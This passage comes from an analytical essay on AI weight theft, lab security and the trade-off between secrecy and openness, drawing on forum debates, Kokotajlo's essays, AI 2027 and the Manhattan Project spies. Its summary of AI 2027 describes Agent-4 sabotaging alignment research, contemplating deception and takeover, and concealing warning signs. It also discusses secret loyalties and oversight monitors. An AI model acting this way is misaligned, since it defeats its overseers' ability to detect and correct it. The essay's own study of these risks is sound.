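| Chance that Y wins if X goes at full speed | 9% | Under 1% |
| Chance that Y wins if X goes at half speed | 22% | 5% |
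| Time X can spare if it accepts a 10% chance of losing | About 2 weeks | About 13 months |

So uncertainty reduces X's margin more than the theft does on the central estimates. If X knew Y would finish in month 40, it could take an extra 32 months. If it has only Levin's wide range to go on and won't accept more than a one-in-ten chance of losing, it can take about two extra weeks. Without the theft, X could work at half speed and still be less likely to lose than if it worked at full speed after the theft.

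The assumption about luck matters because if AI research turns out to be harder than X expected, it will probably be harder for Y too, which would make a surprise win by Y less likely. But this doesn't change Levin's main point that a theft can use up nearly all the time a cautious leader would feel safe spending, even if the thief is much less likely to win.

Levin would want X to use the time to put more than half its computing power into safety work and to negotiate with Y over checks and power-sharing. Levin doesn't want the weights to leak, but does want the world to learn of the surge more or less as it happens, because the public would then put enormous pressure on X to make such commitments. If the surge stayed secret, X might grab power instead.

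Levin accepts that theft would matter less if going from an automated researcher to a catastrophic AI took a huge amount of computing power, which most thieves would lack. And if misalignment is unlikely but coups and invasions are a serious danger, Levin would probably want more projects to have advanced AI.

### Would easy theft calm a race?

Habryka first replies that fear of an unseen model can drive a race harder than a model both sides can inspect. An analogous case is two countries with equal nuclear arsenals, each of which sees a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. Each builds more weapons as insurance, sees the other doing the same, and builds more again. If both had accurate counts, they could stop. Habryka guesses, without much confidence, that the best stable arrangement is one in which major nations can access each other's models.

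Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster news about a rival usually helps firms to stop gives this some support. Better visibility would also help X in Levin's example. If X could judge Y's progress as accurately as its own, it could spare about seven months after the theft, up from two weeks, at the same one-in-ten risk. But Y's theft only shows Y what X has. To learn more about Y, X would have to steal from Y in turn, or Y would have to let it in. What Y learns may not reassure it either, because it finds out that X is probably less than a year from superintelligence while it needs more than three years itself. Y might ask for a deal, but it might also turn to sabotage.

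Another participant asked whether rivals could instead query each other's models without holding the weights. Habryka answered that they could not easily be sure they were querying the strongest model, or that its owner had not weakened it beforehand. One objection to the nuclear comparison was that stealing a model gives the thief a working copy, whereas counting a rival's warheads does not give you any. Another was that a model that does AI research helps build its own successor, while having more warheads makes a country only slightly better at producing them. Habryka agreed that this second objection is an important argument against letting such models spread.

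He also replies that a sprint is less tempting if rivals can copy the result almost immediately, but he considers this a smaller benefit than visibility. It also depends on rivals being able to use what they steal, and in Levin's example a rival with a fifth of the chips remains far behind after the theft.

Weak security today reduces a government's incentive to race to superintelligence only if it expects thieves to be able to take the final model too. Suppose that sole possession of superintelligence is worth 10 to a government, a rival's sole possession is worth 0, and sharing it is worth 4. Let *p* be the chance that the first government to build it can keep the final model secure. Being first is then worth 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), and being second is worth 4(1 − *p*). The advantage of being first is therefore 10*p*, whatever sharing is worth.

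Greenblatt doubts that it will be. He focuses on when extreme security arrives, and describes how it could come at a bad time. In his scenario, an AI lab with weak security builds a model that speeds up AI research about tenfold. The lab builds it for commercial reasons, so the risk of theft doesn't deter it. China steals the model immediately, much as it does in the fictional timeline *AI 2027*, and the US government then secures the lab. Later models are safe from theft, but China's research has sped up so much that the United States races towards AI far smarter than humans to stay ahead.

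This combines the drawbacks of weak and strong security. The early theft removes the lead that would have allowed time for caution, and the later security makes winning valuable again. Greenblatt thinks that if extreme security had been ready before the tenfold model, the United States would have had a larger lead, a better negotiating position and probably a longer delay before superintelligence.

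A lab that had neglected security might have to stop work until its security caught up, and some people would welcome that pause. Greenblatt doubts it would happen, especially if progress is fast. He would also prefer to pause later, when a transformative AI is already available.

One reply to Greenblatt was that security good enough to stop a state may never arrive. No one has ever protected something as widely used as a model's weights from a determined government, and attackers have a great advantage against any system that needs internet access or thousands of authorised users. If such security never arrives, *p* stays low and Habryka's second argument gets stronger. But governments would have to believe this in advance, because a government that expects to protect its final model will race to build it even if that expectation turns out to be wrong.

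### Does weak security discourage investment?

Peter Jordan's short post *Hot Take* applies the same reasoning to investors and argues that better security could make things worse. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so only a philanthropist would fund AGI. With perfect security, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate everyone else, which would create a huge incentive to invest and race. Jordan infers that each step towards better security makes racing more attractive.

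But Jordan pointed out that the argument seemed to predict something false. He believed governments could almost certainly steal from the leading labs, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion explicitly to build AGI. He asked readers why investors would pay for something that several governments would immediately take.

If the risk of theft discourages investment in AI labs, the effect has been too weak to stop a very large investment boom. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written in mid-2026, concludes that labs still cannot keep out the most capable states. It also reports that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and OpenAI at $852 billion in March. They might have valued well-protected companies even more highly, so these figures do not rule out a deterrent effect.

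A state that steals a model may not take the developer's customers. Banerjee argues that a state short of chips could not compete with OpenAI on price. Selling access would also risk exposing the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious service. A government that keeps the model for its own research avoids this risk, but takes no sales from the developer.

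Developers also recover a significant part of a leading model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins fall, according to the policy analyst Dean Ball (quoted in Willison 2026). An investor who expects this has less reason to care whether a foreign intelligence service has a copy of the model. Jordan found it equally mysterious that people fund models anyone may download, but such funding suggests that investors do not always need exclusive possession.

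Investors may also not have thought much about theft, since no leading developer is publicly known to have had its weights stolen. A well-publicised theft followed by a cheap foreign rival might change their minds. Until then, the argument probably fits governments better than investors, because a government pursuing AGI for military advantage loses that advantage if its rival gets a copy.

In a separate discussion of weight security, Habryka suggested that leaks might cut AI companies' profits enough to outweigh the benefit of keeping models from spreading. Another commenter doubted that anyone skilled enough to steal OpenAI's weights would do it just to post them online, and suggested that people who want to weaken the incentive to develop AI could tax it heavily instead. A tax would reduce profits without giving anyone a dangerous model. Jordan's post leaves out misuse, and he says the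 case for better security is much stronger for people who worry mainly about that.

### Which safeguards survive a theft

Zach Stein-Perlman started that discussion with a post saying that weight security was underrated, even though AI safety researchers already rated it highly. If critical models leak to people who won't deploy them safely, he wrote, "approximately nothing else matters". It is much harder to make a model that would be safe even if stolen than one that is safe when its developer runs it, which is already hard.

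Some safeguards are part of the model, and others belong to the service around it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first limited it to about 200 organisations. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, the public version, Fable 5, keeps those abilities, but extra safety layers block cybersecurity requests or send them to a weaker model. Someone who stole the weights would have the abilities without those layers.

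| Safeguard | Where it is | What remains after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, rerouting and limits on who may use the model | The developer's service | Nothing |
| Monitoring that catches a misaligned model misbehaving | The developer's service and staff | Nothing, unless the thief builds its own |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | The weights | Little, if the thief wants it gone |
| Removal of dangerous knowledge | The weights | Possibly a good deal |
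| Goals that match what the user intends | The weights | Probably most of it |

Stein-Perlman therefore favours work on properties that a thief is unlikely to reverse, mainly alignment. A government that steals a model for research does not want the model to deceive it, so it has a reason to keep whatever makes the model honest with its user. But it may still want the model to help with weapons or repression. The kind of alignment most likely to survive a theft is obedience to whoever controls the model, which lowers the risk of humans losing control of it but does not reduce the risk of misuse or dictatorship.

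The loss of monitoring is more worrying during a surge. A developer that doesn't fully trust its model may still use it under close supervision, with limited permissions and people checking its work. A thief gets the model without that supervision and may not know why it was needed.

A thief may also steal models that never had the usual safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds that developers keep for internal use, including versions that answer every request and versions trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the behavior. It proposes stronger protection for any internal model that poses more risk than the company's best public model.

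Habryka objects to Stein-Perlman's view, arguing that the original owner might not be careful either. He expects all the likely developers of highly capable AI to scale up about as fast as they can. He considers a theft bad because it adds another chance for something to go wrong, but he does not think it changes the overall odds drastically. He still supports work on securing weights.

This objection is weaker the more dangerous the leader already is. Suppose a careful leader has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless thief has a 50% chance. If the two risks are independent, the theft raises the total from 10% to 55%. If both have a 90% chance, it raises the total only from 90% to 99%. Stein-Perlman's claim is strongest for people who think at least one leading lab would use extra time well. Someone as pessimistic about the labs as Habryka would see less to lose from a theft.

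The two risks would be correlated, since the thief is running the same model. If the model is misaligned in a way that neither side can detect, both may fail together, and the theft adds little risk. The theft adds the most risk when the leader would have found the fault and the thief would not.

Other commenters thought Stein-Perlman had overstated the case. One argued that a thief always starts behind, and another replied that the thief could take the weights as soon as training finished. A third hoped that reasonable developers with most of the world's compute could keep most of the power even if a dangerous copy was outside their control, as long as attack was not much easier than defence. That condition could fail for an engineered pandemic, since spreading a disease may be far easier than protecting everyone from it.

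### How well labs protect their weights

RAND grades security from level 1 to level 5. Level 3 is meant to protect against criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most leading labs were approaching level 3. In mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading labs at roughly level 3, with some level 4 measures in place. Anthropic, for example, restricts which programs its computers may run and limits how fast data can leave its systems. With security at this level, a foreign government that badly wanted a lab's weights would have a realistic chance of getting them.

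The models worth stealing are getting better at research. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could replace the company's researchers, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. Those scores can't be compared directly with the 90% in Levin's example, but a thief trying to speed up its own research would probably want the newer model most.

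In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with that model, but said the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". In April 2026, it learned that a few outside contractors had used Mythos Preview without permission. Nobody took the weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

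As of September 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading lab's weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese copying American agencies described that month was distillation by six firms. But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights. The consultancy Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) that a security official at one lab was not worried about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. Gladstone's founders pointed out that this assumes thieves would reveal what they had stolen.

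In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Brundage disputes that state-proof security is out of reach and argues that weights are a good focus for security work. The largest models take up terabytes, and almost nobody needs to handle the files directly, even among the lab's researchers. Data centres could therefore let questions and answers through while making it very hard for the weights to leave. Brundage compares this with protecting the private keys behind secure internet traffic, which companies do successfully even though billions of people depend on those keys.

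Brundage is much less hopeful about protecting algorithmic secrets. RAND also finds them far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. Strong weight security would keep Y from starting with X's model, but leaked methods could still shorten the 18 months Y needs to build its own.

AI is speeding up attackers' work. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the typical time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Better models can also help defenders, as one of the LessWrong commenters noted, so they might improve security in time to protect later models.

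The main obstacle to strict security may be that the first company to adopt it would lose ground to its competitors. Brundage explains that strict security slows research because fewer people can work with each model and colleagues can share less. He gives a 50% slowdown as an example of what no company would accept, though most single measures slow research far less. In Levin's example, working at half speed would delay X by eight months, while X would lose 18 months to the theft. If a rival government were X's only competitor, even security that halved its speed would be worth adopting.

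X would also have domestic competitors. When Brundage was writing, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. An eight-month delay would have put a competitor that had not spent the time on security in the lead, and that competitor's weights would then have been the ones worth stealing. Brundage therefore wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing better protection. A lab that was far ahead because of a surge would be less likely to lose its lead during the delay, but it would need the protection in place before it trained the model that put it ahead.

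## The case that secrecy is the greater danger

Security strict enough to stop a foreign government would also keep out most of the people who might notice that a model was unsafe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, has come to think this is the bigger danger. In April 2025 he published an AI Futures Project essay against training AGI in secret, in which he gave up his earlier view that openness would mostly intensify a race.

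### Who would check a secret project

Kokotajlo guesses that leading labs usually announce a new capability three to nine months after first having it. He expects a longer delay with AGI, partly because the AI would do much of the work, so fewer employees would need to know about it than in earlier secret technology projects. The lab's leaders would also have reasons to stay quiet. They would fear a public backlash and competitors racing harder, and might privately fear being shut down. Kokotajlo allows that secrecy could fail if AGI had to learn from something hard to hide, such as millions of conversations with customers.

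The few dozen people left to judge whether the AI was trustworthy would face questions with no settled answers. Suppose a redesign would let people follow the AI's reasoning, but it would take a lot of time and weaken the system, and nobody was sure it would work. Most of the staff think the AI is probably fine as it is. In Kokotajlo's account, a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide whether to go ahead with the redesign, and they would have strong reasons not to.

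He has a cynical explanation for why the White House would be involved. If an employee spoke up about a project the President knew nothing about, the government might close it, but a President who had already backed the project would see the same employee as a traitor. That President could not evaluate the technical case for safety, and would hesitate to bring in many outside specialists to review it because each of them might leak. Telling the administration would also achieve little once it was a partner, so a worried employee would have to go to Congress, the courts or the press.

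Kokotajlo expects so few reviewers to miss serious errors. Engineers can fix many alignment failures once they notice them, but some failures would lead the AI to stop people from noticing. A single failure of that sort could be catastrophic once the AI is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their systems. He points out that SpaceX's new rockets have blown up despite detailed simulations and well-tested laws of physics. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a training process will produce. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is aligned.

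The last part of the argument applies even if the AI is obedient, because its owners could ask it to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a less dramatic case, in which leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear being put on trial if they gave up power and ask the AI how to avoid that.

METR's experience somewhat supports the claim that secrecy makes reviewers miss things. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post by a METR evaluator, describes a review of loss-of-control risk at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The evaluators could only ask questions with an obvious connection to misalignment, so they could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff vetted the answers. For months, only a handful of people at METR could discuss everything they had learned,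 and many new considerations came up once they could talk to more colleagues. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Confidentiality narrowed the review, but nobody knows whether a wider one would have found a dangerous fault.

Stix and colleagues published their primer in the same month as Kokotajlo's essay and also drew attention to AI systems used inside the companies. They call the governance of these systems a "critical blind spot" and expect companies to use the most advanced ones internally first. Most safety policies have concentrated on testing before public release. METR explains that this approach comes from products such as cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer. A model that does research for its own developer can be dangerous before its release.

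### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would set off an intense race, and that the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to take power and resources from everyone else. He now thinks much of this race is happening anyway, so news of a milestone would add little to it. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying, as he says the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb project.

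Kokotajlo's view of the race depends on rivals already working almost as hard as they can, which is difficult to establish. He himself expects the leaders of a secret project to worry that publicity would make their competitors race harder. Those leaders may be wrong, but they would know the industry well. Rivals can also speed up without working harder, for example by dropping a research direction that the leading lab has shown to be a dead end.

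His other reason is the risk that someone will use AGI to seize power. He once thought the best way to stop bad people from doing this was for good people to build AGI first. He now expects the situation to be so chaotic that even good people will be tempted, and he believes there is a realistic alternative in which nobody gets that much power. A reader who shares this worry can accept a somewhat closer race in exchange for openness, while for other readers the case for openness depends almost entirely on whether rivals would speed up.

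Kokotajlo also says he used to think about openness too simply, as a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. He now favours a compromise that would open the latest systems to public scrutiny and outside research but keep the weights out of terrorists' hands. His argument therefore supports leaks of information far more than leaks of capability. He is not confident in the general argument, though he is more confident in it than in any particular policy.

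### Would openness speed up American rivals?

In his last footnote, Kokotajlo responds to the objection that disclosure would do too much harm. He suspects that project leaders and officials will exaggerate the harm, since he expects their main foreign adversaries to already know what is going on. Arguments about why a system is safe would not help anyone build a stronger one.

That covers China, but a commenter on the essay asked about other American companies and developers of open-weight models, which are unlikely to spy on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the United States. Internal test scores would show these competitors which research directions were working and help them raise money. Access to the models would help them with distillation. Kokotajlo does not address this in his footnote.

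Another participant replied that the main question was whether the leader would spend more on safety if its American competitors were further behind. This participant also thought that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening, while the public can dismiss the same reports as hype until a credible source confirms them. If so, competitors would learn less from a well-documented leak than the public would. The participant accepted that transparency would probably increase spending on safety, but put the chance that public pressure would reduce that spending at 2% to 20%.

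Industry gossip probably leaves out the details that matter most, though, and Anthropic redacted such details from METR's assessment of the company's acceleration. The redactions suggest that knowing roughly what is happening is different from knowing how it is happening. They don't prove that the redacted evidence would have helped much, because Anthropic also had commercial reasons to be careful.

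The commenter also raised the question of which companies would learn from which. It would be better for careful companies to learn from reckless ones than the reverse. If the most careful companies also protect their secrets best, a rule requiring disclosure would expose more of their secrets than other companies'. Leaks might do the opposite, since a company with poor security is easier to steal from. But employees of careful companies may be more willing to speak out, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

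In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave a fuller answer in a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so he now favors disclosing algorithmic secrets too. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that if every company could see every new method immediately, none would gain a lasting advantage by finding one.

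The plan gives the example of "neuralese", a way for models to reason in long lists of numbers that people cannot read. Many researchers think safety would suffer if models stopped reasoning in English. Each company still has a reason to work on neuralese, because a competitor might develop it first. If all research were public, each company could see that nobody else was making a serious attempt, and its competitors would immediately share any advantage it gained by trying.

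The plan also casts doubt on how well secrecy would protect methods. It estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak if companies published nearly all their research. About 47% would still leak if researchers worked inside a secure site but could go home. The figure falls to 14% only if they cannot leave or send information out. These are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. If the guesses are close, a company that lets its researchers go home would keep only about 20 percentage points more of its progress secret than one that publishes nearly everything.

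However, the plan requires the United States and China to agree to inspect each other's data centres and slow algorithmic progress, and it requires all the leading companies to publish. A leak from one company would meet neither condition. Its competitors would get its methods and keep their own private, so everyone would still have a reason to look for the next secret. A METR evaluator writing in Planned Obsolescence would like to see full transparency, but concedes that it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up a large part of the American lead over China.

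Publishing methods could also be dangerous even with a deal in place. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic feared that researchers would discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Controls on large data centres would then do little. Kokotajlo replied that restricting publication would have some benefits but would probably make it harder for the public to assess the risks. He was open to it given enough political support. Another participant thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress is useful only with a great deal of computing power. If so, a published method mostly helps people who have the chips. If that is wrong, a leaked algorithm could be as hard to contain as leaked weights, and much easier to copy down.

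### One project or several

A company that is far ahead has no equal that could catch its mistakes or resist it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, consider whether a government should create that situation by merging the Western AGI projects into one. They find the answer very unclear, but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

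One of their concerns is that a project could give its AI a *secret loyalty*, meaning that it would covertly serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Independent experts would be more likely to find it if they had similar systems of their own. A government could impose checks on a single project, but whoever controlled the project might later set them aside. Competition is harder to end because each company needs to sell good products to survive.

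Hadshar and Davidson accept that competing companies have a reason to neglect safety. They add that competition can also encourage safety, since companies may examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Merging the companies' projects would reduce racing within the West but might increase it with China. The merged project could have more chips and a longer lead, and so more time to be careful. But China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the model weights.

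Their conclusion depends partly on how they rank the dangers. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks it is 50% might reasonably prefer one well-secured project with time to spare, even if that somewhat weakened the balance of power.

A capability surge could leave the West with one dominant project even without a merger. Planned Obsolescence explains that the leading companies have been only a few months apart, but that a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability once AI greatly accelerated research. The post considers keeping several companies level, but warns that this would be hard to arrange and that a closer race leaves less room for safety work. Forethought suggests limiting a lead by making the leader sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective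 computing power of its best one. A thief would have no reason to take only these weaker models.

Critics of Forethought's analysis replied that every extra project adds another chance of disaster. One compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some disastrous ones. If each project had an independent 5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster among five projects would be 23%. This argument holds only if a single misaligned AI could do more harm than several aligned ones could prevent. The critic thought it could, because people are easy to kill and threaten.

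A defender of the analysis answered that one good project might also save the rest. It could share a reliable alignment method, or produce evidence that ordinary training makes models scheme, convincing enough that every other developer would have to take the problem seriously. The critic thought a shared method would be 75% likely to make a real difference, but doubted that companies would give away something so valuable. The critic initially gave the evidence a 30% chance of making a real difference, and became somewhat more hopeful during the exchange.

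The defender conceded that the balance could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. This seriously weakens the hope that a theft during a surge would restore a balance of power, because the surge might be what takes AI past that point. The concession matters less for a leak of information, since evidence that a model schemes can warn every other developer without giving any of them a new model to take risks with.

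Another objection was that several projects would be only as secure as the weakest of them. In the first critic's made-up example, a thief has a 50% chance of breaking into a single project. With three projects, the thief spends less effort on each and has a 33% chance per project, but a 70% chance of breaking into at least one. This is a serious problem if the three have equally good models. In a surge they don't, and the thief gains much less by breaking into a company that is far behind. But weaker companies are also less useful as a check on the leader, so it is hard to have the benefit of several projects without the security problem.

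### A theft and a leaked memo in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo explored both kinds of leak in *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional timeline he wrote with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In mid-2026 in the story, the leading Chinese company, "DeepCent", is about six months behind the leading American one, "OpenBrain", and Chinese intelligence is deciding when to steal OpenBrain's weights. It may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will tighten its security after a theft.

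By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of the company's algorithmic research. OpenBrain does not release the model, and only a small internal group, a few dozen American officials and many Chinese spies know what it can do. In February, Chinese agents steal the weights in less than two hours. OpenBrain detects the transfer, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The White House also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

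In August, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, though it is moving at half the pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. But OpenBrain's AI now makes the company's algorithmic research 25 times faster, so those two months could contain up to four years of ordinary progress in algorithms.

In September the safety team finds signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against the company. It performs better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it were using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools for reading its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover at odd moments. The team writes a memo and asks to stop using Agent-4. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind. The February theft has helped make a pause look too risky.

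A whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times* in October. The American public hears of Agent-4 for the first time, although Chinese spies already had the plans for it. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the government sets up a committee with OpenBrain's management to oversee the company.

*AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. In November, China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and the Americans refuse because they think they are winning. AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

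In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, partly because of public pressure. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research, and the copies' answers contradict one another enough to give the company the evidence it needs to shut the model down. Its more transparent replacement speeds up research by a factor of 20 instead of 70, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

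The second ending supports Kokotajlo's claim that more outside reviewers would find more faults, but he helped to write it, so it isn't independent evidence. In that ending, the leak helps to expose a dangerous AI, but the response to it concentrates power, which is what some people who favour leaks fear. In November, with OpenBrain's lead shrinking, the United States closes the AGI projects of five other American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. This removes the competitors who might have checked the people in charge, and an oversight committee of between ten and twenty members now controls nearly all of America's advanced AI. A footnote compares the members to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a few people with the power to shape every later generation.

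In both endings, publicity informs people but leaves them to decide what to do. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a similar complaint about the later plan, objecting that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. Under that plan, when a worrying discovery emerges, the American and Chinese leaders bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they reach an agreement. Kokotajlo's side replied that even this would be a significant improvement on the present.

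*AI 2027* is also hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals will race as hard as they can regardless. In the scenario, China's leader distrusts software companies and commits fully to AI only in mid-2026. China then pools its research and sends most of its new chips to a single site. If a convincing leak had come a year earlier, China might well have committed sooner.

### What a written scenario can show

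Kokotajlo's group calls this method "scenario scrutiny", which Lawfare describes as testing a policy by detailing how it might work in practice. The method is good at exposing steps that a short argument leaves out. For example, nobody can leak a memo about misalignment until somebody has noticed the misalignment. The group thinks it "very plausible" that a model like Agent-4 would not get caught, in which case the whistleblower would have nothing to show the press. In the scenario, OpenBrain also sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety in May, partly to prevent leaks, so it may have been lucky that anyone willing to speak was still there in October.

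A scenario cannot show how likely any of this is. The authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and got comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded it and started again. This probably removed some implausible steps, but the result is still their judgement. They say the part covering 2027 is much less grounded than the earlier part, and that progress could be up to about five times faster or slower.

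It cannot isolate the effect of either the weight theft or the memo leak, because the two endings split after both have happened. Finding out what the theft changed would require rerunning the story without it to see whether a longer lead made the committee more willing to stop. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, comes closer to a controlled comparison. It has two paths for each of its five core scenarios and varies the speed of progress and whether one actor or several dominate, but it does not vary whether leaks occur.

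*Superintelligence soon*, a Faster, Please! piece about *AI 2040*, proposes that one plainly absurd premise should discredit a whole scenario. That seems too strict for this purpose, since a reader can find the February theft believable and the events of 2030 absurd. But a long chain of believable steps can still be very unlikely, and vivid details make that easy to forget.

Parts of the scenario have held up well so far. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits it with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. It also put OpenBrain's security at RAND's level 3 in mid-2026, about where outside assessors placed the leading labs then. The scenario sets the theft in February 2027, so nobody can check that prediction yet.

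The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates several times. In July 2025 it moved its median forecast for an AI that could do all of a top engineer's coding to a year and a half later. That November it added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI, and that its median dates had always been somewhat later. In December it replaced a graph that it had drawn incorrectly. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the later dates, but during 2026 new results moved one of the main inputs toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo had estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every 5.5 months, and an AI Futures Project update shortened that to four.

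None of these revisions changes the order of the theft and the memo, but a slower pace could change the memo's effect. In the scenario, the events from the newspaper headline to the committee's vote take one month, and Congress has time for little more than subpoenas. At a fifth of that speed, Congress would have five months, which might be enough to hold hearings and pass a law that also applied to OpenBrain's American competitors.

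## The atomic bomb: a leak that ended a monopoly

*AI 2027* is fiction, but Kokotajlo also supports his case against secrecy with a real leak. During the Second World War, the United States and Britain developed the atomic bomb in secret through the Manhattan Project, and several people inside it spied for the Soviet Union. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of nearly the same design, ending a four-year American monopoly.

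### What the spies passed on

Moscow first learned that a bomb was feasible in October 1941, when a spy in London passed on a secret British study. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says the Soviet government did nothing with the study for almost a year (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, suspected that such good information was a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it.

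The most useful information came later, from two physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist, arrived with the British team in 1944. He told Moscow that some plutonium atoms split on their own, which can make a simple bomb go off too early and fizzle. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test, so they had not known this. Fuchs also described the solution, an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. According to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Beria had a detailed plan of this bomb by October 1945.

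Theodore Hall, an American, was about 19 when he contacted Soviet agents in New York in October 1944. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Theodore Hall* records that he gave them a report on the Los Alamos scientists and the basic science of the implosion bomb. He later passed on details of the bomb and of ways to purify plutonium. Hall did not know about Fuchs, so Moscow could probably check each man's reports against the other's.

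According to The Independent's *Obituary*, Hall explained in the 1990s that he had worried about an American monopoly on the bomb after the war. He feared that another depression might bring a fascist government to power in the United States, and that this government might use the bomb to dominate the world. Gusterson (2023) adds that Hall had heard that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, considered the Soviet Union the bomb's real target.

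Hall's account, given 50 years later, is almost the only evidence of his motives. In a late statement he admitted he had been mistaken about "the nature of the Soviet state", but said he was not ashamed of what he had done. He had thought hard about how the American government might misuse the bomb and much less about the government he was giving it to. Someone who passed an AI lab's secrets to a foreign state to prevent a dictatorship at home would need to judge both governments correctly.

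### How much time espionage saved

Most estimates of the time Fuchs saved the Soviet Union fall between six months and two years. Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* reports that in November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put it at one to two years. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) gives much the same figure. According to Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017), the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov put it at one or two years at most. Later writers may be repeating earlier ones, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

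Time's *Spies* reported that a congressional committee said Fuchs had done more damage than any other spy "in the history of nations". History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, however, says that saving the Soviets six months to two years was insignificant compared with a nuclear confrontation that lasted decades.

The leak helped mainly by giving Soviet scientists a design that worked. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet bomb laboratory, told The Independent that they set aside their own design because the American one "had already been tested". But they still needed nearly four years to build the bomb after Beria received the plan. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. Khariton had found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany that spring, and Kurchatov thought this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That find may therefore have helped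 about as much as the spies did, by some estimates.

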